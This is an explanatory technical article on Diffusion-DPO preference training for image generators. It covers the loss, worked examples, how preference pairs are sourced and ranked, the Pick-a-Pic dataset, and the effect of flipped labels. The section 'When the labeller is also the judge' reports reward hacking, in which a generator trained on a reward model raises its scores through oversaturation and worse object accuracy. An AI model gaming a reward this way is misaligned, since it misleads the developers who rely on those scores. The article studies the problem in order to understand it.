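# Building preference pairs for training image diffusion models: human labels, machine rankings and the model's own samples

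## How a diffusion model learns from pairs of images

Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two images, one marked as preferred (the winner) and the other not (the loser). Bram Wallace and colleagues published the method in 2024, adapting it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had devised a year earlier for language models. Developers apply it after the main round of training, because training only on captioned pictures from the internet doesn't directly teach a model to produce what people want. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints: wrong counts and colours, blur, visible artifacts and content nobody asked for.

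The method can train on any pair of images, regardless of who or what made or ranked them. Most of the practical questions about the method come from this flexibility, but they are hard to follow without knowing how training uses a pair.

### Removing noise

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. The training program takes a clean image $x$, picks a random time step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

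$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture remains at each step; at step $T$, almost none does. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and estimates the noise. Training lowers the denoising error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$, which is the squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the estimate. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, using the prompt at every step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the two older models used in much of the research on preference pairs, train and generate on a compressed version of the image (a latent) to save computation.

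Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network estimates a velocity pointing from image to noise, rather than the noise itself. The preference loss has the same form, with the velocity error replacing the noise error, so most of what follows applies to both variants.

### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, connects scores to choices. It gives each image a score $r(c, x)$ for the prompt and sets the probability that a person picks the winner over the loser to

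$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

(Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the noise level $\sigma_t$.) Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. The model allows for some inconsistent choices because it predicts how often an image is preferred, not the result of each comparison. But it assumes that everyone shares one scale, so if two groups of people have opposite tastes, a score fitted to their pooled choices ends up near the average.

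The older way to use such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores an image for a prompt, to a set of human choices. They then train the generator to produce images that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the generator made before fine-tuning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks: every update needs fresh samples, several large networks have to be in memory at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model.

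DPO gets rid of the second stage with a piece of algebra. For a given reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible generator has a known form:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\big(r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $Z(c)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So any generator implies a reward of its own, the implicit reward: an image scores high if the trained model makes it more likely than the reference model did. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the prompt's constant cancels between winner and loser. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two generators:

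$$\hat r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(c, x^w) - \hat r(c, x^l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained model and the reference model.

The formula for $\pi^*$ matters for choosing pairs because the ideal result reweights images that the reference model can produce. An image to which the reference model gives almost no probability stays improbable unless its reward is enormous. Building on this point, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that the original form of DPO should concentrate the generator on the better images within its existing range, but that practical versions for image models often push it outside that range.

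### The Diffusion-DPO loss

A diffusion model cannot cheaply report the probability of a finished image, because that would mean summing over every denoising path that could have led to it. Wallace and colleagues got around this in a few moves, which Lai and colleagues set out in full. They compare whole denoising paths instead of finished images. They replace the resulting loss, which is still impractical, by an upper bound on it. They then estimate the bound from one randomly drawn time step. At a single step the log-probability ratio is, up to a constant factor, a difference between two denoising errors. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, known as the RankDPO paper, restate the outcome like this:

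$$s(x^*, c, t, \theta) = \|\epsilon^* - \epsilon_\theta(x^*_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^* - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^*_t, c)\|^2$$

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c, x^w, x^l) \sim D,\; t}\; \log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big(s(x^w, c, t, \theta) - s(x^l, c, t, \theta)\big)\Big)$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $c$ the prompt, $x^w$ the winner and $x^l$ the loser; $x^*$ stands for either image.
- $t$ is the random time step, $\epsilon^*$ the noise added to the image and $x^*_t$ the noisy result.
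- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model in training and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model.
- $s$ is the change in denoising error relative to the reference model. Negative means that the trained model denoises this image better than the reference model does, so the implicit reward is high when $s$ is low.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in error counts, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, time steps and noise.

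In an example with one pair and one time step, the reference model's error on the winner, averaged over the entries of the latent, is 0.102 and the trained model's is 0.100. On the loser, the reference model's error is 0.120 and the trained model's is 0.121. The example uses a $\beta$ of 1000, which is in the range people use. *DeRaDiff* (2026), for instance, works with SDXL models aligned at 500, 1000 and 2000.

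| | Reference error | Trained error | $s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner | 0.102 | 0.100 | −0.002 |
| Loser | 0.120 | 0.121 | +0.001 |

The difference $s(x^w) - s(x^l)$ is −0.003. Multiplying it by −1000 gives a margin of 3, so the modelled probability that the winner beats the loser is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. The loss is $-\log 0.953$, about 0.05. Before training, the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The loser's error was higher than the winner's from the start, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference model.

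The strength of the push on the margin is one minus the modelled probability. It has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 now, so a pair that the model already orders correctly has little further influence. If the label is wrong and the model orders the images opposite to it by the same margin of 3, the loss is 3.05. The push is then 0.953, about twenty times as strong, which is how mislabelled pairs harm training.

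Karthik and colleagues slightly overstate the loss's effect when they describe it as ensuring that denoising improves on the winner and worsens on the loser. If the winner's error had risen to 0.103 and the loser's to 0.124, the margin would also be 3 and the loss the same, although the trained model would denoise both images worse than before. Han and colleagues blame the subtracted loser term for pulling a model away from realistic images, and they add a second term that ties training to the winners.

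A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, according to Lai and colleagues, and makes the update more sensitive to the error gap, according to *Diffusion-DPO*, a documentation page for the current training library VeRL-Omni. These effects are compatible. At $\beta = 1000$, a gap of 0.003 is enough to reach 95%, after which the pressure to widen the gap fades. At $\beta = 100$, the same gap gives only 57%, and the model has to move ten times as far from the reference to reach 95%. Published values of $\beta$ may not be directly comparable, because VeRL-Omni writes the loss with $\beta/2$. In the $\beta = 1000$ example, this would reduce the margin from 3 to 1.5 and raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.20.

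### Who makes the images, and who ranks them

Building a preference pair means choosing who or what makes the images and, separately, who or what decides which is better. The common names for kinds of pairs don't clearly separate these two choices.

| Kind of pair | Who makes the images | Who ranks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-labelled | Existing generators | People, such as the users of the web app behind the Pick-a-Pic dataset |
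| Reward-ranked | Existing generators, often several | One reward model, or several in combination |
| Real-against-generated | A camera or an artist for the winner, a generator for the loser | Nobody: the real image wins by rule |
| On-policy | The model in training, or a recent checkpoint of it | Usually a reward model; possibly people or the model itself |

A pair can be both human-labelled and on-policy, because the first term describes who ranked the images and the second describes where they came from. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of language models, counts data as on-policy if they come from the current model or a recent checkpoint. There is no agreed cut-off for "recent". An off-policy pair has at least one image from another source, such as a different generator, a much older checkpoint or a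 camera, so a photograph paired with a fresh sample from the model is off-policy.

The loss does not require on-policy pairs. Lai and colleagues write that, for reward models too, the labelled pairs need not come from the reference model, but that pairs from models close to the one in training reduce distribution shift, the difference between the images in the pairs and the images the model produces.

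In offline training, the whole set of pairs is fixed before training begins. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO was originally an offline method. In online training, the current model generates new images as training proceeds, and a judge ranks them. VeRL-Omni does this by default. For each prompt, the model samples a group of images (16 in the example recipe), a reward function scores them, and the best and worst become the pair.

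Training in repeated rounds falls between offline and online training. The model trains on one batch of pairs, generates images for the next batch, and trains again. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the whole range for language models with a single setting, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy that generates the samples. Training is fully online if the copy is refreshed after every update, and offline if it is never refreshed.

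Offline pairs can still be on-policy at the start of training. Karthik and colleagues built one of their comparison sets by sampling SDXL several times per prompt with different random seeds, before training it on the results. Such pairs match the model exactly at the first update and a little less at each one after that. Working offline costs less because no judge has to be available during training, an advantage that is nearly decisive when the judges are human.

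### How researchers measure the result

Most papers report scores from reward models. One of these, PickScore, starts from CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, and was fine-tuned on roughly 500,000 choices from Pick-a-Pic, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). The second version of the Human Preference Score, HPSv2, also starts from CLIP. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that its training data consists of 798,000 human choices on 433,760 image pairs from various generators. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network, and learned from 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who judged fidelity and harmlessness as well as the match to the prompt. Its scores typically run from about −2 to +2. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 but ignores the prompt, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*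 (2023) points out, so a beautiful image of the wrong subject can still get the top score.

Raw scores are hard to interpret, so many papers convert them into win rates. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), the fine-tuned model and the original each generate an image from the same prompt and random seed. The win rate is the share of cases in which the fine-tuned model's image scores higher, by any margin.

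GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether an image contains what its prompt describes. GenEval has 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks most of the answers. DPG-Bench uses prompts averaging 67 words; a second model answers a list of questions about each image, and the score is the percentage it gets right. Both are useful here because neither depends on a preference model, but they are becoming outdated. SDXL's GenEval score was 0.55 in the RankDPO paper, while *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 0.87 and GPT-Image-2 at 0.89. It gives its own GenEval and DPG-Bench results "for reference only" because both benchmarks align so poorly with human preference. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 190 of 227 images that GenEval's checker had failed. That audit covered only the failures, so it gives no overall error rate, but it suggests that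 a gap of a few points between two strong models means little. GenEval is probably still informative for gains on SDXL, which starts much lower.

To measure human win rates, researchers show people two images for a prompt and ask them to pick one. This comes closest to measuring the actual goal, but it is expensive, so the samples are small. Karthik and colleagues used 450 prompts.

### When the labeller is also the judge

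Suppose a reward model responds to real quality and also, by accident of its training, to saturated colours. Rank a batch of images with it, and the winners will be somewhat better and somewhat more saturated than the losers. Train on those pairs, and the generator moves in both directions. Score the new images with the same reward model, and the extra saturation counts as improvement. The higher score shows that training worked in the sense of transferring the reward model's ranking to the generator. It can't separate the part that people would endorse from the part that they wouldn't. (The reverse result would be informative. If the score fails to rise even on the model that chose the pairs, something has gone wrong.)

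If a reward model ranked the pairs, its quirks enter training through the labels. This is easy to overlook because DPO has no reward model in the training loop.

There is decent evidence that the quirks are real. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but PickScore showed no steady gain, and the images became oversaturated and less accurate about objects and their arrangement. They also assembled 202 pairs in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPS scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 84 and ImageReward in 133, compared with 101 expected by chance. The training used reinforcement learning, which optimizes a reward much harder than one pass over fixed pairs does, so the damage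 under DPO may well be milder. However, the reward models' weakness at detecting defects would affect any pairs they rank.

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), compared preference pairs built with different reward models. For most reward models, training on the pairs they ranked gave better results than the untuned model or training on randomly chosen pairs, including when GPT-4 did the judging, so these labels carry real information. In the later version, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the model trained on HPSv2's rankings scored higher than most competitors on public reward models. GPT-4's evaluations gave the same result for one of the two base models, but for the other they mostly favored the model trained on PickScore's rankings. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 and many other reward models share biases.

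Judging a generator with a different reward model from the one that ranked its training pairs helps only to the extent that the two reward models are independent. PickScore and HPSv2 learned from different people's choices but started from the same CLIP network. PickScore and a generator trained directly on Pick-a-Pic pairs reflect the same people's choices. Scoring that generator with PickScore is less circular than using a reward model to grade a generator trained on its own rankings, because it tests whether the generator learned what Pick-a-Pic's users like, but it is weak evidence about what anyone else likes. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports win rates over plain SDXL for SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic and tested on Pick-a-Pic prompts. They are 72.6% by PickScore, 73.3% by HPSv2, 68.1% by ImageReward and 50.9% by the aesthetic predictor.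 Because HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on labels collected elsewhere, their agreement with PickScore makes it hard to attribute the gain to Pick-a-Pic's data alone.

Comparisons between methods have a related problem. *PCPO* (2025) observes that a method with access to several reward models draws indirectly on all the human choices behind them, which gives it an edge over a method trained on a single dataset if those reward models, or similar ones, do the grading. Research on language models calls the general problem "preference leakage", after the paper *Preference Leakage* (2025). Using a second judge is a partial remedy. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, answer the same benchmark questions and reports both sets of results.

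Human raters avoid the circularity, but their judgments depend on who they are. When *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) asked experts to guess which image the app's users had chosen, the experts were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for PickScore. The experts, like a panel of outside raters, did not know what a user had in mind when typing the prompt.

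## Pick-a-Pic: pairs chosen by users of a web app

The users in that test had come to a website to make pictures, and they compared images as they worked. Yuval Kirstain and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and the image-generation company Stability AI, built the site because companies mostly kept their large records of text-to-image users' preferences private. The team released its data publicly, and it became a standard training set for Diffusion-DPO and the methods researchers compare with it.

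### From one prompt to a chain of pairs

*Pick-a-Pic* describes a web app in which the user writes a prompt, sees two generated images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they edit or clear the prompt.

Suppose the app first shows images A and B, and the user picks A. The app replaces B with image C, and the user picks A again. The app then replaces C with image D, and the user picks D. These choices add three pairs to the dataset: A over B, A over C, and D over A. The pairs share a prompt and contain four different images rather than six. A appears in all three, twice as the winner and once as the loser.

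The dataset's totals fit this pattern. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports that the training set of the second public version has 959,040 pairs but only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image. Without repeats there would be 1,918,080, so each image appears in nearly two pairs on average. An unbroken chain of comparisons uses one more image than it has pairs. The training set has 70,762 more images than pairs, so it probably contains about 70,000 chains, a little more than the number of prompts (about 59,000).

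The replacement rule also makes a favorite harder to beat over time. If the user judges consistently and new images are no better or worse on average than old ones, the third image has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and the fifteenth has a 1 in 15 chance. A chain of 14 comparisons, about the average for a prompt, would then have only about three different winners. Most losers would appear in only one comparison, so their labels would rest on one judgment by one person. Real users are less consistent, but the data must still contain far fewer distinct winners than pairs. This matters for SFT and self-play methods, which train on the winners without using the images users rejected.

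The recurring images cause a different problem for Diffusion-DPO. The pair "D over A" counts against A, even though the user preferred A to B and C. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that one noisy comparison can push down an image that is strong within its group. They instead group the images for each prompt, score them with PickScore, and raise or lower each image's implicit reward according to its standing in the group. Their version of SDXL scores 59.2% on GenEval, compared with 57.2% for Diffusion-DPO and 55.1% for plain SDXL. Because they also replaced the users' labels with PickScore's ratings, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using whole groups.

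The usual Diffusion-DPO loss also weights prompts unequally. It averages over pairs, so a prompt with 60 comparisons has 60 times the weight of a prompt with one. A user who kept comparing images for one prompt influences the result far more than a user who was satisfied at once.

### Who took part, and in what format

The team recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and asked for their consent to publish the prompts and choices. The app required a Gmail or Discord login and blocked prompts containing phrases from a list of sexual and other unsafe terms. It capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit the team raised from time to time. The team monitored activity logs and banned people who generated forbidden content, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged images unreasonably fast.

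These controls should stop most bots and the most careless users, but not someone who clicks at a believable speed without looking closely. The team acknowledges that some users may have judged images carelessly. Some unsafe images also got past the filters.

Before choosing a format, the team piloted three: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with a tie button. Users engaged most with the last format, and it also produced the best agreement between raters. The paper gives no figures for the pilot, but the result makes sense. Without a tie button, a user who sees no difference has to pick at random, and the dataset records that pick as a preference.

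### Versions and sizes

Papers often say only that they used "Pick-a-Pic", although its published counts differ a good deal.

| | Comparisons | Prompts | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything gathered by the time of the 2023 paper | 968,965 | 66,798 | 6,394 |
| Training set in that paper's experiments | 583,747 | 37,523 | 4,375 |
| Version 2, as used for preference training | 851,293 | 58,960 | not given |

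The first row is a running total. For the paper's experiments, the team took an earlier snapshot, removed unsafe prompts and banned users, and set aside 500 examples for validation and 500 for testing. Each of these examples has a different prompt from a different user, and none of their prompts appear in the training set. Version 1, the first public release, is about the same size as this snapshot. *BalancedDPO* (2025) describes Pick-a-Pic as having more than 500,000 examples and 35,000 prompts.

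The version 2 figures come from Wallace and colleagues, who removed ties because Diffusion-DPO needs a winner in each pair. Their count is 107,747 (11%) lower than the 959,040 pairs in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization*, most likely because of the ties.

### Where the images came from

The app drew on several generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

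$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the guidance scale. A value of 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and larger values tend to give more vivid images. The choices on the test prompts alone cover 45 models, if each combination of generator and scale counts as a separate model.

The variety let the team compare settings as well as images. When both images came from the same early SDXL variant, users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. They also usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The labels therefore partly reflect a general preference for certain generators and settings, which has little to do with any particular prompt. A model trained on these pairs can probably make some of its gains by imitating the look of high guidance. Users do like that look, so the labels aren't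 wrong, but a developer could get part of the same effect by raising the guidance scale.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is not on the list, so every pair is off-policy for it. The images from Dreamlike Photoreal are closer to its output than the others.

### How PickScore learned from the choices

PickScore was the team's own first use of the data. It starts from a large version of CLIP, which turns a prompt and an image into vectors, and it scores the image by how well the two vectors match:

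$$r(c, x) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(c) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

$E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the text and image networks, and $T$ is a learned constant. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, the predicted probability that the user picks the first is

$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{r(c, x_1)}}{e^{r(c, x_1)} + e^{r(c, x_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(c, x_1) - r(c, x_2)\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Training moves $\hat{p}_1$ toward 1 if the user picked the first image, toward 0 if the user picked the second, and toward 0.5 for a tie. Ties therefore help to train PickScore, by pulling the two scores together, while Diffusion-DPO throws them away. The team also weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt, which removes the advantage of prompts with long chains.

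Training PickScore took 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one pass over the data, and finished in under an hour on eight A100 GPUs. In another version, PickScore was also trained to distinguish the chosen image from images for other prompts in the same batch, and accuracy on the test set fell from 70.5% to 65.2%.

### What the labels measure

The accuracy figures are shares of the available points on the 500 test examples. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. PickScore earned 70.5%, human annotators 68.0%, the original HPS 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1%, CLIP without fine-tuning 60.8%, and the aesthetic predictor and a random classifier 56.8% each.

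The random baseline scores 56.8%, above the 50% expected from picking one of the two images at random, probably because it includes a tie threshold tuned to raise its score. Guessing "tie" every time earns half a point on each pair with a winner and a full point on each tie, which would come to exactly 56.8% if 68 of the 500 labels were ties. The annotators covered only about a quarter of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score.

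The team overstates PickScore's result by calling it superhuman. The human annotators were the team's friends and colleagues. With 500 examples, each score has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so a gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance. PickScore had also trained on hundreds of thousands of choices from the same app. The results do clearly show that other people and models often fail to predict what a user picked.

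Careless clicking accounts for some of this, but there are at least two other causes. One is that prompts leave out details. Someone who types "A panda bear as a mad scientist" may have a cartoon or a film still in mind. The team cites these missing details as a reason to collect labels from real users.

Taste is the other cause, and Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Personalize at Test Time*. They studied 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had each made at least 61 choices. They trained a network to rate images on 50 visual dimensions and modelled each user's preference as a weighted sum of the ratings. They held out 50 choices per user and predicted about 69.5% of them correctly with one set of weights for everybody, and about 77% with separate weights for each user. When they froze the rating network and personalized only the weights, accuracy still rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

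If the disagreements were all random error, a user's past choices would not help predict that user's later ones any better than everyone's choices do. So a good part of the disagreement looks like stable differences between people. The effect may be smaller than it appears, though, because Bai and colleagues describe holding out pairs rather than whole prompts, and winning images in Pick-a-Pic reappear in later pairs. If pairs that share an image landed on both sides of the split, some test images had already appeared in training, which would make prediction easier.

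Diffusion-DPO fits one implicit reward for all users, so a sincere minority choice acts as label noise, just as a careless click does. Several methods try to filter out or reweight such pairs, but they can't easily distinguish sincere choices from careless ones.

Users' preferences still have a lot in common. The team generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, using Dreamlike Photoreal with different seeds and different stock phrases added to the prompt, and used PickScore to select the best image for each prompt. Annotators preferred its selection to CLIP's in 71.3% of cases, and to an image from the unmodified prompt in 71.4%. These annotators hadn't written the prompts either, so PickScore must have learned something from the app's users that applies to other people.

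A paper on a self-play method that trains on Pick-a-Pic's winners reports how often different scorers rated the user's winner above the loser in a sample of 500 training prompts. PickScore did so 74.07% of the time, ImageReward 62.00%, HPS 61.54% and the aesthetic predictor 51.89%. PickScore had probably trained on many of the same pairs, which would inflate its figure, but it still disagreed with about a quarter of the labels.

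The aesthetic predictor does barely better than chance at predicting users' choices, so ranking pairs by its scores would not reproduce those choices. Users may still care about beauty, because the predictor doesn't use the prompt and may be poor at separating two images of the same subject. PickScore, which was trained on these users' choices, often selects more attractive images than CLIP does, sometimes even when they match the prompt less accurately.

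### The case for user choices, and against

Pick-a-Pic's main strength is that the people judging the images were the ones who wanted them. Paid annotators can check an image against written criteria, but only the user knows what the prompt was for. The prompts also represent what people ask for better than the photo captions in older benchmarks do. They include ninja teddy bears, galactic squid and sneaker advertisements, while the captions describe kitchens and people on mopeds. Training on these pairs therefore covers the kinds of requests a generator will receive, or at least those that hobbyists on social media were making in 2023.

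The usual argument against Pick-a-Pic is its cost. Karthik and colleagues put the price of version 2 at nearly $50,000, or about 6 cents a pair, and offer a far cheaper set ranked by reward models. Their figure is best treated as a rough indication of what such a collection costs. It doesn't come from the dataset's creators, and it can't be a wage bill, since the app relied on people who wanted to make images.

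Age seems to me the more serious problem with the dataset, because money can't fix it for the existing pairs.

The images are 512 pixels on a side, while most new models already produced 1,024-pixel images when Karthik and colleagues wrote in 2024. The generators date from 2022 and 2023, so in most pairs the user chose between two images that are poor by current standards. A developer with a current model would learn little from many of these comparisons, because the model no longer makes the mistakes that decided them.

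Some winners also have obvious faults. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from version 2 in which the preferred image has garbled details or unnatural colours. A label identifies the better of two images, even if both are bad, and Diffusion-DPO still rewards the model for denoising the faulty winner better than the loser. The replacement rule should help somewhat in long chains, where the final winner has beaten many alternatives, but not in chains that stop after one comparison. The paper's examples are selected, so they don't show how common these faulty winners are.

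### Other human-labelled sets

For ImageReward, crowd workers used written criteria to rank images for 8,878 existing prompts. These labels are probably more consistent than Pick-a-Pic's, but they measure how well an image meets the criteria, and the workers have no picture of their own in mind. HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, averages 1.8 choices per pair, so for at least some pairs a second choice can help identify a careless or unusual one. Pick-a-Pic's chains normally produce only one choice per pair.

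HPDv3, a successor from 2025, also contains professional photographs, which its creators took from photography platforms and filtered for aesthetic quality. The quality of its best images is therefore not limited by what a generator can produce. Chen and colleagues use these photographs as winners in their own pairs.

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) describes two further sets, with images from newer generators. Open-image-preferences compares images from FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and a set from the company Rapidata covers DALL-E 3, Flux.1 Pro, Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers wanted pairs that differed only subtly in quality, so they had to screen both sets for severe artifacts first.

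## Wrong and conflicting labels in Pick-a-Pic, and three repairs

The labels in Pick-a-Pic mix mistakes, personal tastes and compromises, and Diffusion-DPO trains on all of them in the same way. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show an apparent mistake, where the prompt asks for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water and the label favors an image that is both less well made and further from the prompt. They also asked 25 people about a pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the image the user had rejected, and seven agreed with the user. That label is probably a matter of taste rather than a mistake.

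In other pairs, each image is better in a different respect. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the right animals in the right places, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The rejected image has better details and a worse layout. Preferring the first image is reasonable, but the label doesn't record that the second has better details.

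Showing the same pair to the same user twice would help to separate careless clicks from firm tastes, because a user who clicked carelessly would often choose differently the second time. The app didn't normally repeat a pair, so anyone cleaning the data has to guess from other evidence.

### What random flips do to a preference

Random errors are the easiest kind to analyze. Suppose people prefer the better image in a certain kind of pair 90% of the time, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The better image ends up as the recorded winner if someone chose it and the label survived (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if someone chose the other image and the label flipped (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The observed rate is therefore 74%. For a true rate $q$ and a flip rate $f$,

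$$q' = (1-f)\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The errors shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, 0.6 in this example. The order stays the same as long as errors flip fewer than half of the labels.

Flipped labels weaken the preference even when they don't reverse it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two images' scores equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Here the flips reduce that gap from 2.20 to 1.05, so a model that fits the flipped labels learns the right order with about half the margin. At $\beta = 1000$, the difference in denoising error needed to fit the labels shrinks from 0.0022 to 0.0010.

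| True rate | True log-odds | Rate after 20% flips | Fitted log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Flipped labels reduce the fitted log-odds most when one image is clearly better. If 20% of labels are flipped, no image can appear to win more than 80% of the time, so the fitted log-odds can't exceed 1.39.

If the flip rate is known, a developer can undo the shrinkage. Robust-DPO, a method from research on language models, does this by subtracting a share of the loss with winner and loser exchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, here with $f$ for the flip rate:

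$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-f)\,L(x^w, x^l) - f\,L(x^l, x^w)}{1-2f}$$

This equals the ordinary loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. At $f = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, because the labels no longer carry information. The correction assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flip, which is unlikely for human labels.

### Why a wrong label pulls harder later

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how wrong labels produce this ceiling. For one pair it is

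$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \ell$$

where $p$ is the modelled probability that the labelled winner beats the labelled loser, and $\ell$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. The factor $1-p$ is the strength of the push, which is large whenever the model disagrees with a label, whether the label is right or wrong.

Suppose again that 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so the correct labels push with a total strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the wrong ones push back with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. As the model learns the right order, $p$ rises on the correctly labelled pairs and falls on the wrong ones. When the margin reaches 1.39, $p$ is 0.8 on the correctly labelled pairs and 0.2 on the others, and progress stops because both groups push with a strength of 0.16. At a margin of 3, the wrong labels would push five times as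 hard as the correct ones, although there are only a quarter as many of them.

This calculation assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike. A large network can also memorize individual labels, and it is probably most likely to do so for the pairs that most strongly influence its training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping random labels in version 2 of Pick-a-Pic and training with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Training on the original labels raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16. With 20% of the labels flipped, the score rose only to 0.00, about half the gain. SDXL also lost about half of its gain. These losses resemble the halved margin in the calculation, but ImageReward isn't measured in log-odds, so the match may be a coincidence. The original labels also contained errors. If 10% were already wrong, flipping 20% of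 all labels at random would make 26% wrong.

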